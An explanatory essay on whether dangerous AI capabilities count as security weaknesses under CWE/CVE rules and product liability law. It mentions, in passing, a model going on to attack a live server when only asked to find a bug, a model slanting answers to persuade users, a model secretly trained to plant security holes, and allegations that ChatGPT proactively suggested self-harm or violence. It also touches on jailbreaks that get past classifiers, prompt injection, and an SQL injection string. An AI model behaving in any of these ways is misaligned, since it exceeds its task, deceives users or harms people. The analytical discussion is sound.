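# Whether dangerous AI capabilities count as weaknesses

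## What a weakness is in software security, and what a dangerous capability is

A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that could substantially help a person cause severe harm. Examples include troubleshooting laboratory work on a pathogen, breaking into a computer network and shifting opinions on a large scale. In software security, a weakness is a condition in a product that can lead to a security hole. Engineers have kept a public list of weaknesses for twenty years so developers can look for known kinds of mistake before they release a product. AI models are now products too, and people disagree about whether their dangerous capabilities belong on such a list.

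SQL injection is a weakness in programs that paste what a user types into a database command written in a language called SQL. MITRE's catalogue entry for it, *CWE-89*, has an example that can be pictured as a web form where users search for items they own. The command fetches the rows where the owner is the logged-in user and the item's name matches the typed text. A user called wiley types `name' OR 'a'='a`. The quotation mark after "name" closes the text early, so the database reads the rest as part of the command. Since "a" always equals "a", the condition holds for every row, and wiley receives everybody's items. A longer string of the same kind deletes every row in the table. The usual fix is a parameterized query, which keeps the typed text separate so that the database cannot read it as part of the command.

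Some language models now on the market can find exploitable bugs in any code a user gives them and explain how an attacker could use them. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) names two, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber, and notes that disclosures of software vulnerabilities were speeding up well before either came out. Defenders already rely on tools like these. At a July 2026 forum, whose notes the CVE Program (2026) published, Ken Williams of the technology company Broadcom said AI tools were producing substantially more findings in both open and closed software. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One reported that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes under discussion needed no human change. A criminal with the same model could use its findings to attack software instead of fixing it.

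The web form did something its developers never wanted. The model did what its user asked, and did it well.

### The official definitions

MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains a list of weaknesses called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). MITRE's *About CWE* defines a weakness as "a condition in a software, firmware, hardware, or service component" that in certain circumstances "could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities". Each entry describes a kind of mistake, so a flaw that allows SQL injection is CWE-89 regardless of which program it is in or who wrote it.

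A sister list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), covers specific flaws in specific versions of products. The organisations that assign its numbers, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), include software suppliers, research groups and firms that pay rewards for bug reports. They must follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which define a vulnerability in two parts. The first part describes an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, with harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second describes any set of conditions or behaviours that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy".

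Confidentiality means only authorized people can read the data, integrity means only authorized people can change it, and availability means the system works when its users need it. A security policy is a rule about who may do what. Some policies are implicit because they are too obvious to write down, such as a shop's rule that customers may not read each other's orders.

The CWE and CVE definitions are circular, since a weakness is something that leads to vulnerabilities and a vulnerability is an instance of a weakness. Classifying an unfamiliar case therefore depends mainly on the security policy and the three kinds of harm. The part of the definition about policy doesn't require the developer to have made a mistake. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of vulnerability reports, uses the same wording, and its list of causes includes design decisions and changes in the environment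 as well as software defects. Showing that the developer intended the design is therefore not a complete defence.

### Four questions from the numbering rules

The current rules, version 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026. They contain nothing written specially for dangerous capabilities. They do forbid a CNA to treat the type of technology, AI included, as the sole basis for deciding whether to assign a number, so a model should get the same treatment as a database. Four questions come out of the definition and the rules around it:

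1. Is the condition in an identifiable product?
2. Does it let someone break an explicit or implicit security policy?
3. Does it harm confidentiality, integrity or availability?
4. Can someone fix it independently of other problems?

Every CVE record must name at least one affected product, using details such as the supplier, the name and the version. The web form meets this requirement, and so does a bug-finding model on public sale. Two other rules suit models less well. CNAs should not give CVE numbers to vulnerabilities in products that were never publicly available, which would exclude a laboratory's unreleased models, however capable. They should also give separate numbers to products that do not share the vulnerable code, so if five companies each trained a model that could find bugs, the same skill would need five records.

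SQL injection breaks an implicit security policy that the user wiley may see only wiley's items. Whether using the bug-finder breaks a policy depends on what its supplier permits. MITRE defines an attacker as "an actor who attempts to gain access to behaviors or resources" outside the product's intended control sphere for that actor, which is the range of things the product is supposed to let that actor reach. A security engineer who pays for a bug-finder and asks it for bugs stays inside that sphere. A thief with a paid account does too, if the supplier sells to anyone and sets no conditions.

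Suppose instead that the supplier reserves exploit-writing for vetted customers, and a stranger obtains it with a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The stranger has broken a policy and reached behaviour outside the intended sphere. But this happened because the safeguards failed, and the skill they were protecting is the same one the vetted customers pay for.

Even the failed barrier may not get a CVE number. The CVE Program advises CNAs not to count the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques", unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. A classifier, a smaller AI system that inspects requests or answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous, fits this description fairly well because it will miss some. Another jailbreak that gets past it would not obviously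 qualify, but a coding error that switched it off would.

SQL injection harms confidentiality by letting an attacker read data, and integrity by letting the attacker change or delete it. When the bug-finder reports a bug, its own data stays private and its own service keeps running. Harm comes later, if someone exploits the bug in another supplier's program, and that bug can have its own CVE number.

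The definition doesn't specify whose confidentiality, integrity or availability must suffer, so its scope is debatable. Read broadly, it would cover any tool that helps damage a system. The usual practice is narrower. For example, OpenAI (2025), itself a CNA, covers issues that could compromise its own systems, the software it distributes, and data. Advice on growing a pathogen and persuasive political messages fall more clearly outside the definition, because they may contribute to a catastrophe without affecting the confidentiality, integrity or availability of any computer system.

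CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) use the "Independently Fixable" rule to decide whether two reported problems are one vulnerability or two. When they cannot tell, they should assign a single number. The rule does not determine whether a vulnerability exists. CNAs should assign numbers whether or not a fix is available, so a capability is not disqualified just because nobody knows how to remove it.

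The rule is useful here because it shows how much the two examples differ. A developer can fix the web form by rewriting one query, without affecting the rest of the site. A model has no single line of code that makes it good at finding bugs. The skill probably draws on the same understanding of programs that lets the model write and repair them. It would take experiments, not the numbering rules, to find out whether anyone can remove the bug-finding skill and keep the ability to write and repair programs.

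The web form meets all four criteria, but the bug-finder clearly meets only the product criterion. On the ordinary reading, it doesn't meet the harm criterion, and whether it meets the policy criterion depends on the supplier's terms.

The current CVE rules make a capability an unlikely entry on the CVE list, but a determined supplier could still get one added. If a supplier decides that its own product has a vulnerability, CNAs should agree. A CNA that cannot reach a clear decision after an honest effort should lean towards assigning a number. If consensus develops around what the rules call a "Vulnerability-like" issue, the CVE Program must consider whether to update the rules.

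### Harmful tools that work

The nearest precedent is a rule about malware: "General purpose deliberately malicious code MUST NOT be determined to be a Vulnerability." The capital letters mark a prohibition, whereas much of the rulebook only makes recommendations. Ransomware that encrypts a hospital's files is harmful, but it does what its author built it to do. Under this rule it can't get a CVE number, though the vulnerability that let it into the hospital may get one. The rules don't explain why, but a plausible reason is that a CVE record tells people which of their products need attention, and ransomware isn't a product its victims want fixed.

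CNAs may, however, count a legitimate product as a vulnerability if someone has modified it to become malicious, for instance by adding a backdoor. The CWE list also has entries named Embedded Malicious Code, Spyware and Hidden Functionality, as MITRE's record of changes for the latest version shows. A product with a backdoor does something its users didn't expect. A model that someone had secretly trained to plant security holes in the code it writes would fit this category, unlike a model that finds holes when asked.

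If malware, which is built for harm, is not a vulnerability, then a bug-finding model is arguably even less of one, because it is a general-purpose tool built for useful work that criminals can also use. An opponent can reply that ransomware does what its author intended when it causes damage, while a model that helps a criminal does something its developer did not intend. This reply has some force, but it depends on the developer's intentions and so leads back to the question about policy.

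A second precedent concerns progress in technology. Faster computers can make an old cryptographic algorithm breakable, and the rules allow CNAs to treat such a change as a new vulnerability. CNAs assign the records to the old algorithm and the products that use it, not to the faster computer. An AI that is good at finding bugs has a similar effect, because code that was fairly safe when few people could find its bugs becomes less safe once anyone can rent that skill. By this precedent, the records belong to the buggy code. The CVE Program also treats AI as a tool for its own work. In its guidance for a pilot with frontier AI researchers, it tells them to use AI capabilities to assess whether a reported problem is exploitable and likely to matter in practice.

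### A wider sense of the word

So far the argument has depended on the CWE and CVE definitions, and "weakness" has others. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology keeps a public glossary of security terms. NIST's *weakness* entry gives four senses, each from a different source:

| Sense | Does a bug-finding capability meet it? |
|---|---|
| A "defect or characteristic that may lead to undesirable behavior" (from the standard ISO/SAE 21434:2021) | It could. The capability is a characteristic, and helping a thief is undesirable. |
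| Poor coding practices, as the CWE entries exemplify them | No. The skill does not come from bad coding. |
| The CWE definition | Hardly. The model finds vulnerabilities that already exist and does not introduce them. |
| A type of bug or fault that someone can exploit to produce a security-relevant error | No, unless one first assumes that the capability is a fault. |

The first sense includes the word "characteristic", so nothing has to be broken, and a capability of a model that works perfectly can count as a weakness. ISO/SAE 21434 is a standard for the cybersecurity of road vehicles, and a broad term suits engineers who want to list everything about a car that might matter before they judge the risks.

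A definition this broad excludes very little, since nearly any useful property of a powerful tool may lead to undesirable behaviour by somebody. MITRE states a narrower purpose for its own list, which is to help developers and designers eliminate weaknesses before deployment, when doing so is easier and cheaper. A property that the developer wants to keep and customers pay for does not fit that purpose well. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it has a weakness, because one is listing risks and the other is listing things to fix.

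### What the AI entries cover

MITRE has thought about AI. Version 4.20 of the list, from April 2026, has a page for the subject, MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, which holds 17 of the 944 weaknesses then on the list. Thirteen are ordinary software mistakes that also turn up around AI, such as missing authorization checks or giving a program more privileges than it needs. The other four appear in MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*:

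- CWE-1039 covers recognition systems that do not properly detect or handle altered inputs, for example an image classifier that mistakes a doctored picture for something else.
- CWE-1426 covers products that use a generative model without adequately checking its output against "the intended security, content, or privacy policy".
- CWE-1427 covers prompt injection. The product builds prompts out of outside data in such a way that the model cannot tell a user's text from the developer's instructions.
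- CWE-1434 covers settings that make a model produce wrong or unexpected output at an unacceptable rate.

None of the 17 entries is about a model's knowledge or capabilities. CWE-1426 comes closest, because it mentions content. If a company's policy forbids its chatbot to give advice on pathogens, and the software around the model passes such advice on unchecked, the missing check is a weakness that MITRE already lists. Two older entries, Use of Inherently Dangerous Function and Exposed Dangerous Method or Function, are similarly named for the mistake of using or exposing a dangerous function, rather than for the function itself.

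MITRE explains on its page that most weaknesses concern potentially insecure behaviour, whether that behaviour comes from design, code, configuration or data, as in machine learning. This supports the case for listing capabilities, because a capability is not ruled out merely for having come from training data instead of a programmer's code. MITRE also concedes that it is still difficult to distinguish common attacks on AI from the underlying weaknesses, and expects frequent updates.

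The next large update, CWE 5.0, came on 28 October 2026. It added 16 weaknesses and a way to mark the stages of AI development at which a weakness enters a product or a developer can detect it (MITRE, *News & Events*, 2026). The AI-specific group kept the same four members, according to the record of changes.

### Capability, propensity, hazard and safeguard

The CWE and CVE definitions were made for products whose behaviour an engineer can trace to code, a setting or a design choice. Discussing AI models requires some further distinctions.

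A *capability* is something a model can do when asked well, whether or not it normally does it. A *propensity* is what the model tends to do. A *hazard* is something able to cause harm, whether or not anything is wrong with it. A *safeguard* is a measure that keeps a capability from misuse. It may work on the model itself, as when a developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, or it may stand outside the model, like a classifier or an identity check. These invented examples show the differences:

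| | Biology | Cybersecurity | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can work out why a virus culture failed to grow. | The model can find an exploitable bug in unfamiliar code. | The model can write a message that changes a particular reader's mind. |
| Propensity | Asked for a textbook definition, the model volunteers laboratory tips. | Asked to find a bug, the model goes on to attack a live server. | Asked a factual question, the model slants its answer to win the user over. |
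| Hazard | A live culture in a well-run laboratory | A working exploit in a security firm's archive | A file on what each voter fears |
| Safeguard | A classifier blocks questions about making a pathogen more dangerous. | An identity check limits exploit-writing to vetted professionals. | The developer trains the model to refuse to write fake testimonials. |

With the web form, nobody needs to separate capability from propensity, because the same typed text produces the same leak every time. A model, however, may have a skill that it almost never displays, because refusal training can change what users normally see without removing the skill. A tester who prompts the model poorly will conclude that the skill is absent, and may mistake good behaviour for harmlessness.

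A dangerous capability is a hazard in the sense given above, which does not imply that the product is at fault. A laboratory, for example, is not at fault merely because it keeps live cultures in a secure freezer. Calling the capability a weakness in the CWE sense adds the claim that the product's maker should have found and removed it. There are three main views on whether that claim is fair.

On one view, it is fair to call a dangerous capability a weakness because it is a *flaw* in the product. "Flaw" is the broad word for anything wrong with a product, including behaviour outside its stated intent and scope, so this view does not depend on the CVE rules. A second view is that the capability is a working feature and the fault lies in a missing safeguard, the supplier's terms of access, the buggy code the model examined, or the person who misused what the model found. The malware rule supports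 this view. A third view is that the capability is *dual-use*, meaning usable for both legitimate and harmful ends, and that people have to manage it like other hazards, without first deciding whether anything is broken.

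## The view that a dangerous capability is a flaw in the product

People who call a dangerous capability a flaw often begin with how it arose. A developer trains a language model on a very large amount of text and code, and learns much of what it can do only by testing it afterwards. Nobody specifies that the model should help with pathogens. Anthropic has said, for example, that it did not explicitly train its model Mythos Preview to have its cyber skills. On this account, a dangerous capability is a by-product, like sawdust at a sawmill. The mill's owner is responsible for the fire hazard even though nobody ordered the sawdust, and the developer is likewise responsible for the capability.

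A second argument is that a dangerous capability can be a flaw even if the developer intended it. In product liability law, a product can do everything its maker designed it to do and still have a design defect, because the design is less safe than the law requires. The by-product argument, by contrast, works only if the developer did not intend the capability.

### Behaviour outside the stated purpose

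Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, wanted a way to report problems with AI models that the CVE definition leaves out, such as biased output. They call a model's behaviour a flaw if it is unexpected and lies "outside of the defined intent and scope" of the design. Intent means the model's purpose, audience and uses, as its creators or deployers describe them. Scope means the limits of its intended operation, including its known limitations and what it is not designed to do. Suppliers would set out both in a model card, a descriptive document. A flaw does not have to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system, so advice on growing a pathogen could qualify.

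A person who finds a flaw would send the supplier at least one sample input, along with the output that the model should not have produced. The supplier would check that the samples support the report, then decide whether the behaviour contradicts the model card. If the supplier rejected the report, the reporter could appeal to an independent panel. Cattell and colleagues want the panel because the supplier may be the only party able to verify the problem, and should not also be the only judge of it.

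Developers accept that models make mistakes. A spam filter that misses one message does not have a flaw worth reporting. But some outputs are unacceptable to a developer even once, and usable advice on a pathogen would presumably be one of them.

Suppose a shop runs a customer-service bot built on a general-purpose model. According to its card, the bot answers questions about orders, deliveries and returns. A tester gets it to work out why a virus culture failed to grow. The shop did not expect this behaviour, which is far outside the bot's stated purpose, so the tester's report of a flaw should be accepted.

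The report would also succeed if the bot had written a sonnet, because the definition covers any behaviour that does not belong in the product, whether or not it is dangerous. The shop therefore needs another reason to treat the virus advice as more urgent than the sonnet. The flaw may also not be in the underlying model. Cattell and colleagues describe a language model whose card lists hate speech as a possible output, inside a larger system whose card lists a detector that blocks it. If the shop added a biology filter in the same way, its bot would match its card, but the underlying model could still troubleshoot virus cultures.

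One example is a general coding model that can write working exploits, meaning code that takes advantage of a bug. According to its card, the model writes, reviews and repairs programs, and customers may use it for security testing. Security testers write exploits to prove that a bug is real, so the behaviour is within the stated intent and a report about it should fail.

If the supplier changes the card to say that the model is not for writing exploits, the same output looks like a flaw. But a supplier can also reduce what counts as a flaw by promising less. Cattell and colleagues would let suppliers use the scope section to exclude known issues that they cannot or do not intend to fix in the next year. They observe that the company Mistral released a base model with a card too sparse for a process like theirs, and that offering a model for others to build on rules out many reportable flaws.

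Their proposed remedy is a "Common Use" clause, which would require a supplier to add a use to the card and accept reports about it once enough customers use the model that way. The threshold could be a percentage of users or a number of deployments. This would stop a supplier from treating a common use as out of scope. It would do less about dangerous capabilities, because a catastrophe may result from one person's use. If exploit-writing became a recognized use, it would also be harder to argue that it is outside the model's scope.

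The word "unexpected" also limits the definition. A developer that measures a skill before release and publishes the results can hardly be surprised by it afterwards. Mythos Preview's cyber skills may have been unexpected during training, but not after Anthropic had described them. Read literally, the definition fits the narrow bot much better than the general model, which it fits badly, especially when the developer already knows a lot about the danger.

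### Products that work and are still defective

In a case that reached the Tenth Circuit (2003), a US federal appeals court, the plaintiff argued that a riding lawnmower working as its maker intended was unreasonably dangerous because an operator could reverse it with the blades turning. A child behind the mower would suffer worse injuries than if the blades had stopped. The plaintiff objected that Sears had sold the mower without an available safety feature that prevents the operator from reversing while the blades are engaged, and did not claim that any part was broken.

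US states use different tests for such claims. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI relies on three of them. The last two columns below show how these tests apply to the mower and the coding model.

| Test | What the injured person argues | The mower | A model that writes exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer expectations | The product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. | Would an ordinary buyer expect the blades to stop in reverse? | Programmers who buy the model may well expect this skill. Most of the people at risk are not customers. |
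| Risk against utility | The dangers of the design outweigh its benefits. | How useful is it to mow backwards? | Does the help to attackers outweigh the help to people who find and repair bugs? |
| Reasonable alternative design | The maker could have reduced the risk with a feasible change. | A feature that prevents reversing with the blades on | A version that writes exploits only for vetted customers |

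The choice of test can decide a case. In Oklahoma, which uses the consumer expectations test, even an excellent alternative design would not be enough to prove a defect. The Tenth Circuit (1999) explained that under the state's law, a product is not defective just because someone could make it safer. The manufacturer is responsible only if a defect makes the product less safe than the ordinary consumer expects.

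The mower case also supports the flaw view because the missing feature is a safeguard, and the plaintiff treated its absence as a defect in the mower itself. By the same reasoning, a model that lacks refusals, a classifier or an identity check could be defective even if nobody knows how to remove the underlying skill.

Manufacturers often respond that the user misused the product. Under New Jersey law, as set out in the Third Circuit's *Port Auths. of NY & NJ v. Arcadian Corp* (1999), another federal appeals ruling, an injured person can still win if the misuse was *objectively foreseeable*, which means that a manufacturer could reasonably have anticipated it "in light of the general experience within the industry" at the time. What a particular company knew shows only *subjective* foreseeability, which does not count. New Jersey's courts give the example of a man who has no claim because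 he cut his fingers using a power saw as a nail clipper.

The same court later used this test in a case about a pesticide that growers had mixed with fungicides. In the opinion, which the case-law site Cetient reproduces, the judges repeated that a manufacturer's awareness of earlier misuse was irrelevant. That makes it harder to rely on what one AI developer found in its own tests.

### The ammonium nitrate cases

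The closest precedents concern ammonium nitrate, a useful fertilizer that criminals have used in bombs. On 26 February 1993, terrorists exploded a bomb under the World Trade Center in New York, killing six people. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which owned the building, sued companies that had allegedly made the fertilizer in the bomb. On 19 April 1995, another bomb destroyed the Murrah Building, a federal office block in Oklahoma City. It killed 168 people, according to LexPlug's study brief *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives, USA, Inc*. Victims sued ICI, which they said had made the ammonium nitrate.

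The Port Authority named a specific safer product, an ammonium nitrate fertilizer that would not detonate. In 1968 an inventor, Samuel Porter, had patented a way of making it, and one stated purpose was to deter bombers. The Port Authority said that the extra cost was nominal, and since 1985 any manufacturer could use the process without paying for it. The Port Authority also argued that the manufacturers should have told their distributors to confirm that buyers had a lawful purpose.

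In *Gaines-Tabb v. Ici Explosives USA, Inc* (1996), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma records several versions of the claim made by the Oklahoma plaintiffs. They first argued that ICI had sold explosive-grade ammonium nitrate mislabelled as fertilizer. If it was ordinary fertilizer, they argued, ICI should have used additives that the industry already knew about. They also argued, in the alternative, that nobody should have sold ammonium nitrate as fertilizer at all, because its dangers outweighed its benefits to society. People make similar claims about AI models, ranging from claims that a developer should add a particular safeguard to claims that it should not release the model.

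Judges dismissed both cases before trial, when a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. They therefore assumed that the safer fertilizer would have worked, and still held that the manufacturers were not liable.

The Third Circuit reasoned that the fertilizer was not explosive when it left the factory. The terrorists had to alter it and combine it with other things, and the supplier of a raw material that is not dangerous in itself has no duty to stop a buyer from making something dangerous out of it. Liability under New Jersey's product liability statute also depends on whether a product is safe for its intended purpose, and nobody had alleged that the fertilizer was unsafe on a farm. The judges thought it would be "grossly unfair" to make manufacturers anticipate and prevent a terrorist's use of their products. They left any expansion of liability to the legislature.

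The judges also found that the bombing was not objectively foreseeable. The Port Authority had pointed to an accidental explosion that killed 468 people in Texas City about fifty years earlier, an anti-war bombing at the University of Wisconsin almost thirty years earlier, and scattered attacks abroad. They held that these events made an attack on the scale of the World Trade Center bombing only a remote or theoretical possibility.

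New York law was less favorable still to the Port Authority, because under it even a foreseeable crime might not create a duty. The Third Circuit relied on an earlier case in which someone had put cyanide in capsules of the painkiller Tylenol. The victim's side argued that the manufacturer should have used a tablet form that was harder to tamper with. The manufacturer had no duty to design against the tampering, even though a criminal had poisoned the same product in the same way four years before.

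Both courts also decided that the bombers, not the manufacturers, had legally caused the harm. Under Oklahoma law, a later act breaks the chain of causation if it is independent of what the manufacturer did, sufficient to cause the harm, and not reasonably foreseeable. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma accepted that selling the product may have made the bombing easier. But the sale did not compel or induce anyone to build a bomb. The judge also accepted that ICI could have foreseen that terrorists might use ammonium nitrate, but held that this possibility was not enough when the typical buyer was a farmer.

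The Tenth Circuit upheld that ruling in 1998. According to LexPlug's summary, it also found that the product was not unreasonably dangerous to its ordinary consumer. The ordinary consumers were farmers, and none had experienced an unexpected explosion. This makes the consumer-expectations test a serious problem for the view that a dangerous capability is a flaw, because such a capability mostly threatens people who never bought the product.

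The claim about checking buyers also failed. The Third Circuit found no case that required a manufacturer to give its distributors such a warning, and doubted that one would have stopped terrorists who had gone to such lengths.

William Hoeveler, one of the three judges, agreed with the result but cautioned that both rulings' value as precedents rested largely on "a slender and temporal reed", the finding that the crimes were unforeseeable. More experience, and more failures to use available safeguards, might in time create new duties. His point applies better to New Jersey and Oklahoma than to New York, where foreseeability would not have been enough.

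Governments could also restrict the fertilizer without proving that it was defective. After the Wisconsin bombing, legislators in several US states introduced bills to require a less explosive formula. The bills failed, and the Port Authority alleged that manufacturers had resisted them. The United Kingdom and Ireland did regulate the formula after bombings there, and in 1975 the European Economic Community set standards and allowed its members to require detonation tests. Belgium, Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands banned the sale of certain ammonium nitrate fertilizers. Peru banned sales in 1992 because the Shining Path, an insurgent group, was using fertilizer in its bombs.

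An AI model differs from a bag of fertilizer in some ways that matter to the courts' reasoning. The manufacturers had no control over the fertilizer after they sold it, whereas a developer that runs a model on its own computers handles every request and can change the model or close an account. The terrorists also had to transform the fertilizer, while a criminal may be able to get an exploit from a model just by asking. The comparison is closer for an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. If a buyer retrains such a model to remove its refusals, the developer can argue that the buyer made the dangerous product.

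### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), numbered 2024/2853, rewrote EU product liability law with software in mind. It entered into force on 8 December 2024. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It applies to products placed on the market from that date, and the 1985 directive still governs earlier products.

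The new text lists software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers install it or use it through the cloud. This settles whether software is a product, which can be a difficult question elsewhere. The provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the recitals, which explain the articles, fitness for use does not determine whether a product is defective, so a developer cannot defend a model just by showing that it works.

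Suppose a criminal uses a commercial model to break into a hospital's network, and a patient is injured when equipment stops working. The patient can claim compensation, but must normally prove that the model was defective, that there was damage, and that the defect caused it. The hospital cannot claim for its own damaged equipment, since the directive protects only natural persons and excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes.

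Several provisions would help the patient. A warning does not make a defective product safe, so a notice telling users not to break the law would not be a full defence. If the case's technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may only need to show that a defect is likely, or that it likely caused the harm. A court must also presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence as required, or if the model does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. The developer can try to rebut the presumption in each of these cases.

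This view is hard to apply when a criminal uses the product to cause harm. In judging a product, courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse. The European Union's examples of such misuse are a machine operator who loses concentration and the behaviour of children. Another recital describes foreseeable use as use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Breaking into hospitals is predictable but not lawful. The patient can reply that courts have to take all the circumstances into account, and that the public is entitled to expect some protection from criminals who use a powerful model. It is unclear how courts will treat that reply.

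If a court did find a defect, the criminal's part in the harm would matter much less than it did in Oklahoma. The directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability because a third party's act also contributed to the damage. The recitals give the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability in a product. But this rule applies only if the product is defective, and it does not make a capability a defect.

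The recitals also bear on the by-product argument. A manufacturer that designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for behaviour that causes harm, so a developer could not escape liability by saying that nobody had ordered the behaviour. But the passage mainly concerns products that learn or acquire new features after they reach the market. It applies less clearly to a model whose parameters stay fixed after release, even if users keep discovering new things the model can do.

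Advice on pathogens raises a separate problem because information is not a product under the directive. The content of an e-book, for example, is not covered. A developer might argue that a model's answer is also information, and that the same advice in a book would create no liability. The injured person might answer that the advice came from running software, which is a product under the directive. The European Union states both rules without saying which one governs a chatbot's answers.

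A developer has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The period over which that knowledge is assessed includes the time when the product was under the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer that can still supply updates has control. For a model in the cloud, this period may last as long as the model is on sale. A developer could not easily rely on this defence for a capability it had measured itself. Member states may also withhold the defence in some situations.

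The directive would give the developer of a commercial model a strong reason to look for hazardous behaviour and design against it. It does not oblige anyone to supply updates. But if a model is defective because it lacks an update needed to keep it safe, a developer that still controls the model cannot escape liability by showing that the defect arose after release. Terms of service could not take away an injured person's rights. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, which could exclude some open-weight models, including very capable ones. The directive would not require the developer to remove every skill that a criminal could use. A model is also not defective merely because a better one exists, and Oklahoma has a similar rule.

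### Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called it the first lawsuit of its kind led by a state and accused OpenAI of ignoring safety warnings from inside and outside the company (Fortune, 2026). Less than two weeks later, OpenAI said it was cooperating with an investigation by a coalition of state attorneys general (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026). Florida is also conducting a criminal investigation of the company (Rinkerman, 2026).

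Florida's design-defect claim is mostly about how ChatGPT behaved. The Florida Attorney General argues that ordinary consumers would not expect a chatbot to "proactively provide suggestions about self-harm or violence", or to cause cognitive decline or addiction in teenagers. These claims concern propensity, since a chatbot needs no rare skill to encourage a desperate person, and a developer could in principle correct the behaviour without changing the model's knowledge of biology or programming.

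Some of the allegations are closer to objections to a capability. The complaint alleges that children can readily get tips on self-harm and mass murder from the product. State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* also mentions chat logs connected to the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. If a person planning an attack asks for information and the chatbot supplies it, the objection is to an answer the person wanted, and the case starts to resemble the fertilizer cases.

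Florida's alternative design is less definite than the Port Authority's. The Port Authority could name a patent and describe the cost, whereas the Florida Attorney General says that OpenAI could have built a chatbot without the harmful features and followed its own scientists' advice on safety testing. A win for Florida could establish that a chatbot is a product under the state's law and that the way it converses is part of its design, but not necessarily that a model is defective because it can write an exploit for someone who asks.

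### Unintended skills and deliberate releases

The main objection to the flaw view is that an unintended skill is not a malfunction. A carpenter who learns to hang doors also learns how to take one off its hinges. Nobody set out to teach the second skill and a burglar could use it, but it is not a sign of bad training. Similarly, a model that finds a bug when a user asks for one has read the code correctly. Unplanned skills can also be useful. A developer that discovers its programming model can translate Welsh will probably advertise this, but the definition from Cattell and colleagues could count the translation as a flaw if the model card mentioned only programming.

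This is a good objection to the by-product argument, because where a skill came from does not show whether anything is wrong with it. The sawmill comparison fails at the same point. The owner can sweep up sawdust because it is separate from the planks, but a model's ability to attack programs may not be separate from its ability to repair them.

People who hold the flaw view reply that the capability may have arisen by accident, but a developer that tests a model, learns that it can write exploits and sells it anyway has chosen to sell a model that writes exploits. The Florida Attorney General makes a similar argument about danger in general, alleging that OpenAI and Altman knew of ChatGPT's potential for harm, which by their own account included human extinction, "yet they chose to release their product anyway".

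The reply is right about responsibility, but it abandons the by-product argument, because a skill that the developer knowingly releases is no longer unexpected and may well be part of what the developer intends to sell. The remaining question is whether the design was reasonable. Knowledge matters more to that question, though under New Jersey's rule one company's private test results would not make misuse objectively foreseeable. If several developers test for the same skill and publish their results, those results become part of the industry's general experience. A court would then have more trouble calling the misuse a remote possibility, which is the change that Judge Hoeveler anticipated.

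A developer's knowledge of a danger does not make its product defective. Companies that make kitchen knives know that some buyers could use them to hurt people, but a knife that could not cut a person could not cut meat either. The argument that a product's design is defective is strongest when the developer had a safer version available that would still have done the work its customers wanted.

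## The view that the capability works as intended and the fault lies elsewhere

People pay for a bug-finding model because it finds bugs. Security engineers often conclude from cases like this that a model needs no repair when a criminal misuses its correct answer. They look for the fault in the application that passed the question to the model, in a safeguard that should have stopped the misuse, or in the system the criminal attacked.

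Suppose a thief asks a model for a way into a hospital's booking system, and the model finds an SQL injection bug. The system's supplier can fix the bug by rewriting one query. The exploit then stops working, whether it came from this model, another model or a skilled friend. If the AI developer had instead removed the model's ability to find such bugs, the bug would still be there for anyone else to find.

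### NVIDIA's argument about models and applications

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* applies this reasoning to the CVE list. NVIDIA argues that CVE numbers should generally be assigned to applications and frameworks (the software that loads and runs a model) rather than to the model itself. A trained model is a file of numbers, and NVIDIA expects to find the real vulnerabilities in the code around it, which manages users' sessions and handles their data.

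According to NVIDIA, most CVE entries proposed for models fall into three groups. The first describes ordinary bugs in the surrounding software. The second describes supply chain problems, such as tampering with a model file before customers download it, which NVIDIA would track by other means. The third concerns statistical behaviour, such as memorizing training data or misreading doctored inputs, which NVIDIA wants application developers to allow for in their designs.

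The argument rests on a comparison with an SQL database. In a *blind* SQL injection, the attacker cannot read the data directly, so they send many queries that reveal it one bit at a time. The database answers every query correctly. The fault is in the application, which let a stranger's text reach the database as a command. The web form that showed wiley everybody's items is a simpler case, and engineers would fix the form and leave the database alone. NVIDIA says that when a model receives hostile inputs, including jailbreaks, it likewise computes an answer as its training leads it to, and the fault is in the application, which fails to control access or to notice a malicious query.

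To decide whether a model should get a CVE number, NVIDIA asks two questions:

1. Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property?
2. Is the problem unique to this model, so that a CVE number would help its users identify and fix it?

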